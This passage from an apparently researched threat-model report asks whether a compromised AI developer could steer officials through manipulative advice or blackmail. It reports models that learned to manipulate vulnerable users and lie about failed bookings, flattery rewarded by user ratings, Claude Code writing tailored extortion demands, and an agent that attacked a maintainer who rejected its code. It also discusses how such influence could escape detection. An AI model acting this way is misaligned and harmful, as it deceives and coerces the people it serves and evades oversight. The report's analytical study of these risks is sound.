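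The trial measures openness to advice more than vulnerability to manipulation, because the chatbot was not trying to lead anyone to a particular decision. Research on deliberate persuasion over long periods is at an early stage. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a memory for persuasive dialogue with a particular persona (a described character) and argues that earlier work had not resolved how to adapt a strategy to one persona over many conversations. No published trial has tested whether an AI with access to months of a real person's chats can change that person's mind.

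### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A model can learn to manipulate people without anyone telling it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talked to a chatbot therapist. The researchers made some of these users gullible or overdependent and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

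Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. When the researchers filtered harmful examples out of the training data, some models learned subtler methods. A booking assistant that had lied about failed bookings began talking users out of their trips instead.

If 2% of conversations came from vulnerable users, an inspector who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Manipulation aimed at officials would be far rarer. Even if all 535 members of Congress used ChatGPT, a random sample of one million of its 1.2 billion weekly users would have about a 64% chance of including none of them. To detect such manipulation, an inspector would have to test how the assistant treats officials, for example by setting up accounts that resemble theirs.

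The users in this study were language models, and the researchers designed their feedback. A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively, and later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The update affected users generally, so it supports the claim that ratings can reward bad advice, but not the claim that models target vulnerable users.

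Training a model to change officials' decisions would also be harder than training it to please users. Users rate replies constantly, whereas a minister makes few important decisions and rarely reports what changed her mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues needed 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion for their model that predicted persuasive replies. A controller would have to train the model on conversations with the public and hope that ministers react in the same way.

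### From strangers to one official

The trials could understate what a trusted assistant might do over several months. Participants talked to a stranger for about ten minutes, but an official may consult her assistant every day, and each conversation could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. An assistant can also influence her without arguing, by leaving an awkward report out of a summary or putting one option first. The political trials did not test this kind of influence, because they measured only open argument.

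The experiments could also overstate how well an AI would persuade a minister. The participants were paid to have the conversation and would bear no consequences for changing their minds. A minister faces competing pressure from her party line, civil servants and lobbyists, and she usually knows the subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A minister might also become suspicious of an assistant that suddenly produced 37 claims in favour of one policy.

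An average also reveals little about any one person. A ten-point average could mean that everybody moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved a hundred and the rest did not move. The second case would be much more useful to somebody who could pick out those people in advance. Chat logs might help identify them, but none of these trials tested this.

### Nudging groups and moving individuals

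A critic pointed to the same gap in the evidence in an online discussion of a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the head of an AI company takes power with the help of a secretly loyal AI. The critic said there is plenty of research on nudging large categories of people, but none showing how an AI would get particular people to do distinct things. The critic allowed one possible exception, an AI that reads people unusually well and then blackmails them.

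The scenario's author had a different kind of influence in mind. He thought an AI would already have a good chance if it were as good at politics as the best humans, extremely well informed about what each person wants and knows, and able to coordinate its influence on all of them. Another participant compared such an AI to a million robots that could defeat an army together even if each fought no better than a human expert.

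Another sceptic doubted that slight, deniable nudges could multiply the odds of success by more than ten. Tenfold odds would raise a chance of one in a thousand to about one in a hundred, and an even chance to 91%. By this estimate, subtle influence could decide a close contest but would seldom change the result of a very one-sided one. The sceptic found the scenario more plausible for an AI that is wildly superhuman at politics, so part of the disagreement was about how capable the AI would be.

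The critic is right about the experiments. The donation test comes closest to testing a distinct act, but everyone in it faced the same small request. The reply avoids this problem because it requires only a slight effect on each of many people, which the trials support. It still depends on two untested assumptions, that the AI knows whom to nudge and towards what, and that the nudges don't cancel out.

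### Manipulation compared with blackmail

Manipulation is much easier to hide from its target than blackmail is. Evidence of manipulation is more likely to be inside the developer, in altered instructions or training records, where honest staff could find it.

Hiding the intent to persuade may also make persuasion weaker. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored products got 61.2% of participants to choose one, compared with about 22% for sponsored placement in search results. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot's rate to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Instructing the chatbot to conceal its intent lowered the rate to 40.7%. That is still nearly twice the rate for search, but the effect may be smaller on ministers, who probably have stronger preferences about policy than shoppers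 have about products.

Blackmail has an advantage over advice when the controller needs one particular act. A blackmailer can specify the vote and the deadline, and will soon know whether the target complied. Advice only makes the act more likely. A controller who reads the official's drafts may see that she chose the preferred option, but not whether she would have chosen it anyway. Researchers use a control group to find that out, but a controller trying to influence one minister doesn't have one. Across several hundred officials, unreliable influence on each could still change the result of a close vote.

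The controller can also abandon manipulation more easily than blackmail. If a minister grows suspicious, the assistant can go back to giving honest advice, whereas a blackmailer cannot make her forget a threat. Participants in the shopping trial learned about the sponsored products and could then revise their choice between keeping their product and taking cash. A minister who learned about the slanted advice could also reconsider, but she may find out only after she has signed the contract.

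## Recorded cases of coercion with private information

Researchers cannot ethically blackmail real people, so the evidence on whether threats of exposure work comes from cases that became public. In most of these cases the target refused. But people who give in to a blackmailer rarely announce it, so the public record probably makes blackmail look less effective than it is.

### Threats and promises

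Someone who receives a threat can comply, refuse, report it to the police, or disclose the secret first. If exposure would cost the target *H*, and the chance of exposure is *r* if she refuses and *q* if she complies, then complying is worth at most (*r* − *q*) × *H* to her. For example, if publication would cost a firm $1 million and paying cuts the chance of it from 80% to 30%, the firm should pay at most $500,000, or $50,000 if paying cuts the chance only to 75%.

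A blackmailer cannot prove that they will keep a secret, because data is easy to copy and the target cannot inspect the blackmailer's disks. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the blackmailer may have no reason to keep the promise later. The threat to publish has a similar weakness, since publishing after the target has refused earns the blackmailer nothing and may attract the police. A gang that extorts hundreds of firms has a reason to publish anyway, because it needs to maintain its reputation. A compromised developer that needs secrecy can't build that kind of reputation.

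A blackmailer's promise to stay quiet may be more believable when the blackmailer wants continued cooperation instead of one payment. Once a minister's secret is published, it can't be used against her again, so she might trust the blackmailer to keep it while she is useful. But she would be accepting demands with no end date.

### Hoover's files and the letter to King

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and he kept files on the private lives of politicians. William Sullivan, formerly one of his senior deputies, later said that when the Bureau learned something embarrassing about a senator, an agent would visit him, explain that the information had turned up by chance, and promise discretion. The agent demanded nothing, so the senator had nothing to report, but Sullivan claimed that the senator was under Hoover's control from then on.

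Sullivan is a hostile witness because Hoover forced him out of the FBI in 1971. Hoover's secretary destroyed many of his personal files after he died. It is therefore hard to tell how many senators changed a vote because of what Hoover knew or what they feared he knew.

In November 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter and a tape that supposedly recorded his extramarital affairs. The letter said there was only one thing left for him to do and gave him 34 days to do it, but didn't specify what it was. King thought the writer wanted him to kill himself, though others have read the letter as a demand that he turn down the Nobel Peace Prize. That same month, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told reporters that King was the "most notorious liar in the country", as Democracy Now!'s *The FBI vs. Martin Luther King* (2014) recounts.

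The letter failed. King accepted the prize in Oslo in December, and by the time he heard the tape the deadline had passed. He quickly concluded that only the FBI could have sent it, and three months later he was leading marchers from Selma to Montgomery. A Senate committee confirmed his suspicion about the source more than a decade afterwards. Its investigators said they had found a draft of the letter in Sullivan's files, which Sullivan claimed somebody had planted there, according to Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?*

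King identified the FBI as the sender because few others could have made the recording. A compromised developer could be identified the same way if it used a secret that a minister had told only to her AI assistant. The FBI also depended on journalists to spread stories about King's private life, but they did not print them. A blackmailer today could post such stories online.

### Patients of a Finnish therapy provider

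Vastaamo ran psychotherapy centres across Finland. In 2018, a hacker named Julius Kivimäki copied its database of some 33,000 clients, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2020, he demanded 40 bitcoin, then about €450,000, from the company to keep the therapists' session notes private. Vastaamo refused. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Kivimäki, who had threatened to publish 100 patient profiles a day, then demanded €200 from each patient, rising to €500 if they did not pay within 24 hours.

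Dark Reading's *Hacker sentenced after years of extorting psychotherapy patients* reports that a Finnish court convicted Kivimäki of 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail and 20 counts of the completed offence, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. The counts suggest that about 20 patients paid, or roughly one in a thousand of those he targeted. At the amounts he demanded, their payments would have totalled no more than €10,000.

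This is the best count of individual responses to a threat of exposure, and far below the 30% assumed in the invented example about Congress. At Vastaamo's rate, a blackmailer who threatened 16 legislators would have less than a 2% chance of getting even one to comply. But the rate comes from unusual circumstances. Kivimäki had already published some patients' notes, which gave the other patients little reason to trust him. Patients had a day to work out how to buy bitcoin. They also knew thousands of people had received the same message, which may have made it less frightening than a message meant for one person.

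About 22,000 people, two-thirds of the clients in the database, reported attempts to extort them. Reporting was probably easier for them than it would be for a minister, because the case was national news and they had to admit only to having seen a therapist. A low payment rate makes such threats a poor way to control people, but these threats still did great harm. According to The Independent, a lawyer for some 1,500 victims said that at least a few had killed themselves.

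### The threat that Jeff Bezos published

In January 2019, the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was having an affair. Bezos hired investigators to find out how the paper got his text messages. The paper's publisher, American Media, then told his representatives that it also had intimate photos. It offered not to publish them if Bezos and his lead investigator said publicly that they had no basis for calling its coverage politically motivated.

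On 7 February, Bezos posted the publisher's emails online, including its description of the photos. He pointed out that American Media would have kept the photos and could have published them if he ever departed from the agreed statement. American Media denied that its offer was blackmail, and the Enquirer did not publish the photos.

The demand was for a public statement rather than money, which resembles what a controller might want from an official. Bezos made the threat nearly useless by disclosing first, and turned attention to the people who had made it. He was unusually well placed to do so because the affair was already public and no voters or superiors could dismiss him. A minister with a secret affair would have more to lose, and one who had confessed to a crime might have no good way to disclose it.

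### How often firms pay for silence

Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypted a firm's files and sold it the key. Many now steal the files and threaten to publish them, which is closer to blackmail. Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that advises victims, separately counts the cases in which a gang stole data without encrypting any.

Victims in these cases now pay less often. Coveware estimates in *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) that close to 25% of victims paid in an early campaign that stole data from users of Accellion's file-transfer software. *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (Help Net Security, 2025) and *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Veeam, 2026) give later figures for data theft. For ransomware of all kinds, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Help Net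 Security, 2026) gives an estimate by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, and *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (IDM) gives one by the consultancy S-RM.

| Counted by | Type of case | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Data theft only, Accellion campaign | 2021 | About 25% |
| Coveware | Data theft only | Third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Coveware | Data theft only | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
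| Coveware | All cases | Second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Chainalysis | All ransomware | 2025 | 28% |
| S-RM | All ransomware | 2025 | 24% |

Both of Coveware's payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without payment, according to its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). S-RM found a rise from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but Chainalysis recorded its lowest rate so far in that same year, 2025. The companies' data cover different victims, and Veeam cautions that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample.

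Firms have learned that paying extortionists may not protect them. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised victims it would delete. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data, but the gang later began naming MIP's clients on its website to extort them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). James Finlay of Coveware told ASCII.jp that one victim had paid eight times.

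A blackmailer who intends to keep a victim's secret can still lose control of it. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue, which reportedly paid for their deletion. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that a second criminal group later turned out to have samples of the data. An official who gave in to blackmail by a compromised developer would run the same risk, since anyone who later broke into the developer's systems could find the secret there.

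Attackers have also published stolen data when victims refused to pay. The state of Berlin refused to pay 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million, and the Rhysida gang published nearly six terabytes of its data, including citizens' personal information. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused a demand for 10 million francs, and the attackers leaked 201 gigabytes. In both cases, though, the leaders who refused were mostly protecting other people's information rather than their own reputations.

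Law firms are the main counterexample. In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential client files from several prominent firms and obtained very large payments. The average payment to all groups rose to $1.88 million, even though the median halved to $150,000. A law firm's business depends on confidentiality, so publication can cause it enormous losses, and even a modest reduction in that risk may be worth a large payment.

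An official with a personal secret may be more like the law firm than like Stadler. Companies often have to tell regulators about a data theft whether or not they pay, so they gain less from silence than an official hiding an affair, which nobody has to report. The 15% rate may therefore be too low for officials with such secrets. However, paying money is easier to justify to oneself than changing a vote or dropping an investigation.

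### Extortion with Claude's help

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from organisations and extort them. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025). Claude chose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote what Anthropic described as "psychologically targeted extortion demands" (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*, 2025).

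The case shows that a commercially available model, much less capable than the models of late 2026, could already find valuable material in records stolen from real organisations and tailor demands to the victims. The number of victims who paid is not public, so the campaign provides little evidence that tailored demands work better than ordinary ones. The criminal also wanted money, and it is easier to set a ransom from a balance sheet than to judge what a legislator would do to keep a secret.

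Anthropic caught him because he was using its service, which it was monitoring for abuse. Someone in control of Anthropic would not have had an honest developer monitoring them.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it under a policy that requires a human who understands each change. The agent then looked into his past work and his personal information online, and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent presented invented details as facts.

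Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He did not, and the agent later apologised. This was a poor form of coercion, because the agent had no secret to reveal and published everything at once, leaving nothing to threaten him with. The incident is more useful as evidence that an agent may attack a real person who obstructs it, which until then had happened only in laboratory tests.

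The agent may not have acted alone. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that an anonymous operator came forward and called the project a "social experiment". The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance and not to have read the article before it appeared. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to attack anyone. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI.

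The operator had switched between models from several companies, so a developer that wanted to stop the agent would have seen only part of what it did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

Shambaugh believes the same attack would work today "against the right person". He asks how many people would send $10,000 to keep an affair secret, or even to stop a false accusation backed by a faked picture. The second example suggests that even an innocent target might have reason to pay. But very few of Vastaamo's patients paid when an extortionist demanded a much smaller sum to keep their real therapy notes private.

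### The chance that somebody reports

Any target can report a blackmailer who needs secrecy, including a target who gives in. In the invented example about Congress, suppose each of the 16 legislators within the blackmailer's reach has a 10% chance of reporting the threat. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The earlier figure of 69% counted only the 11 legislators who refused.

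The table shows how the result depends on the number of targets and on how likely each is to report.

| Chance that each target reports | 3 targets | 16 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 56% | 92% |
| 10% | 27% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If the blackmailer threatens 16 people, each must have less than about a 0.65% chance of reporting it for the chance of any report to stay below 10%. Expecting a rate that low seems very optimistic for most kinds of threat, since two-thirds of Vastaamo's clients went to the police.

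Threatening people one at a time helps a blackmailer only a little. If 10% of targets report the threat and the supply of targets is unlimited, the first report would come on average from the tenth target. If 30% give in, the blackmailer would have coerced about three people by then. That might be enough to delay an inquiry, but the blackmailer could carry on without knowing that the tenth target had gone to the police.

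Legislators talk to each other, so their decisions about whether to report a threat are also unlikely to be independent. One who hears that a colleague has been threatened may be more willing to come forward. But if the first victim to report suffers a ruinous leak, the others could be frightened into silence.

### Disguised sources and unspoken threats

A report exposes a compromised developer only if it leads investigators to the developer. If only one report in ten did so, the chance of exposure with 16 targets would fall from 81% to about 15%. A blackmailer might keep the share that low for a while by posing as an ordinary criminal.

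A disguised blackmailer still has to convince the target that they have the secret. The most convincing proof is a detail that few people could know, but that detail also narrows the list of suspects, as it did for King. A secret from an email fetched by an AI agent would be safer to use than one from a private chat, because the email's sender and recipients would also come under suspicion.

Unspoken threats, like the visits that Sullivan described, are less likely to be reported, because the target may not be sure that anyone has threatened her and the police would have little to investigate. But the senators knew who Hoover was and what he might want. An unknown sender would have to make a demand before the target could comply, and a vague demand can fail, as the argument over what the letter to King was asking for shows. A chief executive who openly controlled a developer could hint as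 Hoover did, but this would be much harder for a hidden AI.

Saving the threat for a decisive moment would also make the target less likely to report it in time. If the controller needs her silence only until tomorrow's vote, she would have to report the threat today, and she may first spend weeks consulting a lawyer or her family.

### Cases nobody hears about

When blackmail succeeds, both the blackmailer and the victim usually want to keep it secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that a blackmailer threatens 100 officials and 50 give in. If 2% of the successes and 30% of the failures later became known, the public would learn of one success and 15 failures. Anyone counting the known cases would conclude that blackmail works about 6% of the time, when the real rate is 50%.

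The extortion of firms gives some idea of how much coercion stays hidden. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft, estimates that victims publicly disclose only one ransomware attack in nine. Silent Ransom's internal chats, leaked in 2026, named several victims that had paid to keep their cases out of the news. The leak exposed both those cases and the payments, which would otherwise have stayed secret.

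Vastaamo is less open to this objection than the other cases, because the police learned about most of the targets whether or not they had paid. Even if another hundred patients had paid without telling anyone, the payment rate would have been only about 0.6%. No comparable count exists for individual politicians. Some of Hoover's senators may have done what he wanted for years, and votes cast out of fear would look the same as votes cast in agreement.
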